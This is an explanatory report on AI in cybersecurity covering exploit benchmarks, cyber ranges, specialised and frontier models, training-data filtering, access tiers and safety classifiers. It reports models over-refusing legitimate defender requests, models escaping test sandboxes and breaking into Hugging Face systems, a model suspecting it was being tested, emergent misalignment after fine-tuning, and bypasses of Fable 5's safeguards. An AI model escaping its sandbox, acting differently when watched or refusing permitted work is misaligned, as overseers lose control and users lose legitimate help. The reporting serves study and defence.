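An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software that let an outsider run commands without a password. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven. Organisations that patched on the first day gained from the discovery, but those that waited two weeks might have been safer if the flaw had stayed unknown, at least until an attacker found it.

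### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, attackers exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites, before the patch was released. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker steal data or install malicious software. The Costa Rica News reports that the code had been there for more than ten years, and that one researcher using AI did in a week what would normally have taken a specialist team months.

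A cloud company detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and PHP released its official patch on 21 October. New methods of attack appeared within hours, followed by larger-scale attacks. The Times Leader editorial dates the discovery to August, while The Costa Rica News gives October. Both could be right if the researcher kept the discovery private for a couple of months.

The attackers may have found the flaws independently, in which case the researcher's work came just in time and shortened the attack. But news of the flaws may instead have leaked while people were preparing the patch, and then the discovery caused at least some of the harm. Either way, the four days without an official patch were short compared with the time many website owners would then take to install it.

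Organizations are taking longer to install patches even as attackers exploit flaws sooner. The Costa Rica News cites industry reports that the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025. VulnCheck's average time from publication to attack is much longer, at 80 days, but it has also fallen, from 120 in 2025. The Costa Rica News also cites reports that the median time to finish installing a patch recently rose from 32 days to 43, and Help Net Security reports Palo Alto's estimate that installation takes 55 days on average.

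Organisations often leave flaws unfixed even when they know attackers are using them. According to a study cited in the Times Leader editorial, companies fully fixed only 26% of such flaws last year. Finding another thousand flaws would make very little difference to these companies. Automatic updates, or barriers between databases of the kind Equifax lacked, would probably help more.

### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

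Attackers and defenders also differ in what they get for their money. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on attack and defence tasks with the same basic software and, in most runs, a limit of $2.10 a task. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles that required the agent to obtain a hidden piece of text. In the defence tasks, the agent searched logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company.

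The last two columns of the table show the gain, in percentage points, when the limit rose from $0.80 to the full amount. Kassianik and colleagues calculated the gain by replaying finished runs.

| Model | Attack score | Defence score | Gain on attack | Gain on defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | 10.3 | 0 |

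They concluded that extra spending improves attack more reliably than defence. An attacking agent can use more money to try more ways into a practice system, but a defending agent that has missed the important field in a log tends to spend it on more searches that don't help. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit again, to $4.20, raised its defence score by less than one point.

But the pattern isn't consistent. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence because it already scored above 90% at the lower limit. The defence questions were also old and public. Without access to the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 still got 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 got 54.9%, so the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. Refusals also distort the attack scores. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused every attempt.

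Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't show that cheaper computing favours attackers overall, because the study's defence tasks only covered investigating an intrusion that had already happened. Searching a program for flaws is more like the attack tasks, so a company that spends more on searching its own code could see the same gains as an attacker. Neither set of tasks measured how well an agent can repair a flaw or get a patch installed.

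## Are specialised tools better than general models?

A company that wants AI in its defences can choose between three designs. It can train a small model for one task, such as classifying malware. It can take a language model and train it further on security text or tasks. Or it can put a frontier model, one of the most capable current general-purpose models, into a harness that directs it to security work. Only the small model is strictly narrow AI, because a language model usually keeps many of its other abilities after the extra training.

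| | Small model trained for one task | Language model with extra security training | Frontier model in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Sorts events that resemble its training data | Does well on the tasks it trained for | Finds unknown flaws and carries out long attacks |
| Cost | Very low | Low enough to run on one graphics processor | From cents per alert to hundreds of dollars per simulated attack |
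| Speed | Can score every file or connection | Usually too slow for every event | From seconds to nearly two days |
| Ease of testing | Easy with labelled examples | Easy on set tasks, harder elsewhere | Easy only where someone can check the output |
| Harm if misused | Helps attackers evade the detector | Depends on what it learned to do | Can attack a network with little human help |

People disagree most about ability, and especially about how much of a frontier model's skill a cheaper tool can match.

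### Security skill as a by-product

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its security skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," the company wrote, according to Claw Times. This is plausible because finding a flaw means working out what a program will do with an unusual input, which programmers also do when they debug.

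*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on any security-related tasks. Even if that is true, the vast amount of public text and code used to train such a model almost certainly included vulnerability reports and exploits. The model's security skills may not have required specialised training, but they probably depended on this material.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a pattern that fits Anthropic's account. It estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 this length was doubling every 4.7 months for security tasks. For software engineering, figures from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The two would rise together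 if both depended on one general skill, but they might also do so if AI companies were training hard on both.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack step by step. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By May a newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems.

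| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
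| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges contained planted weaknesses and had no active defenders. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in during every run they finished, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

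To get in, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. A model trained only to classify network traffic couldn't do this. But the published results cover only general-purpose models, so we can't tell from them how far a smaller model with extra security training would have got.

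The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect. Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

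Improving a general model doesn't raise all its security skills equally. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, but in evasion it rose only from 51% to 52%. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

### What extra training and a good harness add

Extra security training can make a small language model very good at particular jobs. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM models with 4–20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), matched or beat frontier models across security benchmarks. The largest CyberPal model came first and the smallest second at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the right category of weakness. This job suits specialised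 training because the categories are fixed and past reports provide plenty of examples. AISLE has a stake in the result because it runs its own system for finding flaws and argues that such systems matter more than the model inside them.

Training can also specialise a model for attack. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a 7-billion-parameter model trained to attack simulated networks. It runs on a single graphics processor and performs about as well as much larger commercial models on penetration-testing tasks. Anyone who stole it would have a working attack tool, so a small, specialised model isn't necessarily safe.

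The harness can make a bigger difference than the model. In ALERT-BENCH, the alert-triage test, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of at most 0.744 with the five standard approaches and 0.958 with AIDA, the structured process. When Tsegai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, AIDA still scored 0.952. Using AIDA therefore raised GPT-4.1's score by at least 0.21, while changing the model lowered it by less than 0.01.

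This comparison is rough because the researchers tested Qwen on a smaller set of alerts, and most of the attacks in the test were easy to pick out. Still, a company could run a model of this size on its own machines, without sending its logs elsewhere. Qwen3.5 9B is a general-purpose model, so its score is evidence that a small general model can do a narrow job inside a good harness, but it doesn't measure the effect of narrow training.

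### Can small models find what Mythos found?

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort, the founder of AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the surrounding system matters more than the model. He thinks many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one expensive model that has to guess where to look.

As evidence, he gave eight small or cheap models a function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, one of Anthropic's most prominent discoveries. All eight found it, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for). On a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, one small model worked out the whole problem, while another called the code "robust".

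Fort acknowledges that the models received the relevant code in advance and that the prompts often contained hints. For the FreeBSD flaw, he told the models that the function handled data from the network and that a particular length value came from the incoming packet. The flaw was a failure to check that length, so the prompt contained a large part of the answer. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search.

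After a reader asked about the repaired function, Fort ran six of the models on it three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. If a model flags both the vulnerable version and the repaired one, its warnings don't help a developer tell them apart.

The task gets much harder when a model has to search a whole file. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, with no description of what was wrong. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in one, and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test and come close on the OpenBSD one, so being given the isolated function seems to have helped it a great deal.

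That experiment may understate what the models can do, because it limited each stage to 15 minutes and 30 uses of a tool. David and Gervais label the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025. Results also vary from flaw to flaw. In tests by the security company Vidoc, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

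*Needles and haystacks*, a test by another company, Semgrep, was less favourable to the models than Fort's. None of them found the flaw reliably, even with only the vulnerable function to read. They could when the prompt explained precisely how the flaw worked, as Semgrep believes AISLE's prompts did.

AISLE has since produced better evidence. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 real vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered. Each model received one to seven files, including the vulnerable one, but no description of the flaw. The best model found 65 of the 95 over four attempts. Mixing models helped because they missed different flaws. Twelve attempts split across three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66.

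Detection rates varied widely by programming language. With a short briefing on the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and only 31% in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. The study didn't test a frontier model as a detector, so it can't measure how much better one would have been.

It also did not measure false alarms directly, because every task contained a real flaw. With the briefing, a model reported an average of 4.1 separate findings for each known flaw it rediscovered. If checking a finding takes $100 of an expert's time, the checking costs about $400 per flaw, while the models cost less than a dollar. Some of the extra findings may be real flaws too, but most files in a large program contain no serious flaw, so a full search would probably produce more findings to check for each real one. A more expensive model that raises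 fewer false alarms could easily be cheaper overall.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's published pipeline over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. At first both seemed to miss the flaw. On a second run a model found it, but the pipeline also passed so many false alarms that the real flaw was hard to pick out.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded from public evidence that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its advantage in discovering flaws was less clear. Anthropic's partners found far more vulnerabilities after they got the model, but they were also spending far more on the search. Epoch AI thinks the advantage in discovery lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, partly because a model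 that can build an exploit can check its own findings.

Fort's experiment also suggests that exploits are harder. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD was too large to fit in one network request, so the model split it across 15. None of the small models proposed this. Several proposed other methods that looked plausible, but nobody ran them.

Fort seems right that small models can recognise many serious flaws once something has narrowed the search. He has much less evidence that they could replace a frontier model in an unguided search of a large C program. Even if he were right on both points, this wouldn't show that narrow AI is better, because most of the models he tested were small general-purpose models.

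Frontier models need direction too. In *Chai* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 searched a cryptography library for two known flaws and found the subtler one only once in all its runs. Chai itself instead has a model propose inputs, and the investigation starts only when one of them produces a reproducible discrepancy.

### The narrowest tool that works

An organisation has good reasons to choose a narrow tool over a general model that does the job equally well. Relins and Birks (2026) argue this in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, using policing as their example. To build a narrow tool, developers have to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure the errors. In doing so, they learn how often the tool is wrong, for which groups of people, and which inputs drive its decisions. A general model needs only a prompt, so an organisation can start using it without doing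 any of this work.

Relins and Birks recommend favouring "technological parsimony" and pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. They also warn that a custom product built on a general model can look like a narrow tool while keeping the model's unpredictability. By that standard, Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, isn't narrow, because it is built on a general model.

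Their argument applies well to a spam filter or a malware classifier, but they overstate how much measured errors can guarantee in security. A detector can fail on a new network or as attackers adapt, so an organisation has to keep measuring its errors after installing it.

A general model's outputs can also be easy to test, depending largely on the task. An agent that must dismiss or escalate an alert gives one of two answers, so its errors can be counted just like a classifier's. Claims of memory flaws are also easy to check. Patches are harder, because a wrong one can pass every automatic test. A written account of an intrusion is harder still, because it can mislead by omission.

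Even when both do the same task, only the general model is open to prompt injection. It can score well on ordinary alerts and still be easy to fool with planted text.

A pause like the one proposed for policing would be hard to justify in computer security, because if defenders stopped using general models, attackers would have no reason to do the same.

### Where narrow tools run out

Narrow tools need labelled data and specialist engineers. Relins and Birks see an advantage in this, because it keeps the number of tools small enough for regulators to follow. But it is mostly a problem for a defender facing a new kind of attack, because there may be no examples to train a tool on, and by the time there are enough, the attacker may have finished. A general model can start work from a written description of the attack.

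Attacks that cross several systems cause a different problem. Tsegai and colleagues point out that older tools, including those that link events into graphs, process evidence by a fixed procedure and can't decide to look for more. If an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. and copies a database, an agent could check the staff calendar, the maintenance schedule and the records of the laptop that made the connection, even if nobody had planned for that combination. But the poor results in the threat-hunting test showed that an agent that can look everywhere may still find little.

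Cost also limits where general models can be used. Axelsson's small installation produced a million log records a day. If an agent cost as much per record as AIDA cost per alert, about 11 cents, it would cost $110,000 a day. A small trained detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would pass on only about 1,000 records, which the agent could investigate for $110. But the agent never receives the malicious records that the detector misses. If the detector catches 70% of the malicious records and the agent recognises 97% of those, the combination catches 68%.

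Narrowly trained models are the better choice today for filtering spam, detecting mass-produced malware and doing the first screening of network traffic, because these tasks involve far too many items for a language model to read. A small model with extra security training is probably enough to sort vulnerability reports into known categories.

A small general model in a well-designed harness may be enough for routine alerts, and for checking files that someone has already picked out, at least in JavaScript and PHP. The advantage of frontier models is clearest in turning flaws into working exploits and in testing a network with a long attack. They also seem the best choice for logic errors and attacks on cryptographic designs, where narrow tools help little.

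Small models are quickly becoming able to do work that once required frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long run on a cyber range cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it roughly matched. The NCSC's Haigh expects open models with skills like Astra's during 2027. As that happens, more security work will move to cheaper models, but these will still be general models with the same potential for misuse.

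## Can a dangerous skill be confined to one domain or one group of users?

A stolen detector is of little use to an attacker except for testing whether an attack can evade it, while a tool that finds flaws produces output that both attackers and defenders want. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use as the reason the company's public models block most security work.

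Training a tool for a single job doesn't prevent dual use. For example, MegaSyn, a program from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, proposes molecules that might make good medicines and normally penalises any it predicts to be toxic. For an experiment published in 2022, the company's researchers reversed the penalty so that the program favoured toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, including some known chemical weapons and many new substances.

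Nobody made or tested any of these substances. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, not how toxic its suggestions really were. Anyone who wanted to use the list would also need a laboratory, materials and skill. An exploit, however, is software, so an attacker can run it as soon as it works. Without that physical barrier, more depends on controlling the model or its users.

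### Keeping the skill out of the model

Developers can filter material that teaches a dangerous skill out of a model's training data. They can also try to remove the skill after training, which is called unlearning.

Some of the best results for filtering training data come from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed text on dual-use biology before training. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. That much training would deter many individuals, but it is little work for an organisation that trains its own models on trillions of tokens.

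Filtering pretraining data is harder to undo than safeguards added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing it took orders of magnitude more computing. In one of them, which used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering also reduced ability in the targeted subject more as the models got larger. This is encouraging, although even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

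The evidence on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is harder to interpret. Its developers left some viral genomes out of the training data, and further training on those genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the filtering may have limited those abilities a lot or very little.

Even a perfect filter on training data only limits what a model learns during training. A user can paste the missing material into a request or give the model a search tool, and a capable model may then be able to use it.

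Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is much harder for hacking than for biology. Dangerous biology depends at least partly on facts found in specific documents, which most users of a language model never need. Repairing software, however, requires some of the same knowledge as attacking it. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a 256-byte space without checking its length. To repair this, a model has to recognize that a longer name would overflow the space. To test the repair, it has to supply a longer name, which is also the first step of an attack. Even if a developer deleted every published exploit from the training data, the model would still learn about overflows from bug reports, patches and programming manuals.

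Turning a crash into control of a machine takes techniques that ordinary programmers seldom need, so a filter might do more good there. But Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which suggests that a model that is good enough at programming can rediscover some of these techniques. In biology, Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at one step in designing gene therapies, also without explicit training for the task.

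Anthropic has had some success holding back a skill close to programming. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited gains in certain kinds of AI research, such as improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company said that performance in these areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5 and that related coding skills did not suffer. Because Opus 5.5 is itself a strong model, this is far from removing the skill. Anthropic did not hold back security skill in the same way. The new model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for its predecessor.

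Defenders want that skill, so a developer has little reason to remove it from every copy. It might be better to train two versions, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it. The protein study mentions a technique that can do this. For hacking, the version without the ability would still have to be good at programming.

### When narrow training has wide effects

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

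On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because training the model to write bad code had led to bad behaviour more generally.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect did not appear in the original control experiments, where the training examples either contained secure code or presented insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving a user something harmful without saying so, and the models may have learned that general pattern along with the code.

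Other researchers have reproduced the effect without code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues did so in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with training data such as bad medical advice, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that the narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training, so nothing really new emerges. If so, a developer should be able to repair the damage. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with only a few hundred harmless examples.

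A company that trains a language model to find vulnerabilities must train it on a lot of vulnerable code. The educational control suggests that this is fairly safe if the examples identify the code as flawed. Training a model to write exploits for anyone who asks would be closer to the condition that damaged the model's other behaviour. A spam filter trained on malicious email doesn't carry this risk because it has no other behaviour to damage.

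Testing a specialised model only on security tasks would miss misaligned behaviour outside security, and a brief test of its general behaviour might miss it too. If one answer in 100 is misaligned, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of finding no misaligned answers.

### Restricting who can use the skill

Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on controlling access to their strongest security models. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers that check requests and outputs and pass risky security work to a weaker model. In tests where nobody tried to get around the classifiers, Fable made no progress on offensive tasks.

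These classifiers involve the same choice of threshold as an intrusion detector. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Because attacks are rare, most of the classifiers' alarms could be false here too. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions, including triggers for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If they trigger in 5% of a million sessions, and 1 session in 1,000 is malicious, then at most 1,000 of the 50,000 interrupted sessions, or 2%, are malicious. But a false alarm does less harm than in a security operations centre, because no analyst has to investigate it and the user still gets an answer from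 a weaker model.

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its verification programme for security professionals and created three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applicants for it together with the US government.

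Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks with 50 attempts at each level of access.

| Access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The poor result for Defense Access is expected, because the test consists of attacks, which that tier is meant to block. Red Team Access seems to remove nearly all of the restriction. The model succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts (68%) at this level, and Anthropic reports 67.6% for the same model without safeguards. The company says it still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware, but none of the 50 attempts was blocked. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, safety therefore depends mostly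 on the vetting, the monitoring and how well the organisation protects its account.

OpenAI's approach is similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers general-purpose models in Daybreak Blue and models trained for security work in Daybreak Red.

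Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports how often the models completed requests for high-risk work, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Much of this difference must come from refusals, because OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, also seems to change very little for this kind of work.

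On 5 November, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, and it planned to give them GPT-6 Cyber within weeks. Restrictions like these delay a skill's spread beyond the first small group, but not for long.

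Researchers and attackers have bypassed the safeguards on several companies' models, including Fable 5. After the US government learned of the Fable case from a report by Amazon researchers, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and most users did not regain access to Fable until 1 July.

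Anthropic argues that the failure was minor. The report included a demonstration of only one exploit, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If that is right, the government cut off a very large number of legitimate users over something attackers could already do with other models. But officials had to decide quickly, and there was no agreed way to judge how serious such a failure was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a failure by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

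Vetting users also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes without a malicious user. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

Anthropic measures this tendency in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model can solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

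### What filters cost defenders

Defenders and attackers ask for help in the same words. For example, someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to copy its method.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that student defenders made during a US national competition, while professional attackers tried to break into their systems. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

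The models were least helpful with some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Attackers make the same claims, and a model can't check them from the text alone. This is a strong argument for verified access, in which the company checks who someone is before the conversation starts.

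These figures probably overstate the problem today. The models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice as a refusal. The newer method of passing a blocked request to a weaker model also does less harm than refusing to answer. But filters still interrupt legitimate work. van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a classifier stopping Opus 5.5 mid-session that September and the older Opus 4.8 taking over. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to text that the user didn't write.

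This could be a serious problem for an agent that investigates alerts automatically. A record of an attack is full of the kind of text that misuse filters flag, so a filter may be most likely to interfere when the attack is real. A person can apply for verification, as van de Meer did the same day, or work without the model, but an agent may stop or finish the job badly, and Campbell and colleagues warn that nobody may notice.

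Filters can become more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. Fixing a failure can make a filter less precise, though. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June stopped more than 99% of attempts to use the reported method, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

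Verification also leaves some people out. Anthropic says it answers most applications for Defense Access within days, but reviews for Red Team Access can take weeks. Researchers who work alone can't currently apply for Red Team Access. Excluding them is a loss because independent researchers find many vulnerabilities, but it is very hard to check what one person intends to do.

### What attackers have done with AI

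In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

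The group used a product that anyone could buy, so vetting of the kind introduced in 2026 might have made the attack harder. Monitoring did help, because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, where the company could see the activity, investigate it and close the accounts. It could not have done this if the attackers had run a model on their own machines.

In May 2026 Google said criminals had built an exploit for a zero-day in a popular administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), Google had high confidence that AI was involved because the exploit's code was unusually tidy, had comments like those in a tutorial, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google said the criminals had not used its own model, Gemini.

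These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, although Google believes that too. The criminals planned to attack many targets at once, but their own mistakes probably hindered them, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company "may have" prevented the attack. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more such cases. He may well be right, because criminals can easily remove clues like these.

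State-backed groups have used AI in less dramatic ways. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits, which helped it build a collection of exploits that would have been impractical to manage by hand. An attacker linked to China used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company with little human supervision. Much of this is ordinary hacking done faster and on a larger scale. None of these accounts suggests that the attackers had a restricted model such as Mythos.

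### How long does restriction last?

A restriction on one company's model works only until attackers can get a similar model somewhere else. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help, and that Zhipu had released it without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

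On ExploitBench, a test using flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that a smaller version built a working exploit from public information about two known flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of open ones. However, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

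The delay in this case was between four and five months, which fits AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks. If the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones.

The lead could shrink if competitors copy the restricted models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This can pass on abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic says that people distill Claude on an industrial scale, and that the protections in Fable 5.2 cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%. But developers can also close the gap by training better models of their own, which protections on Claude won't prevent.

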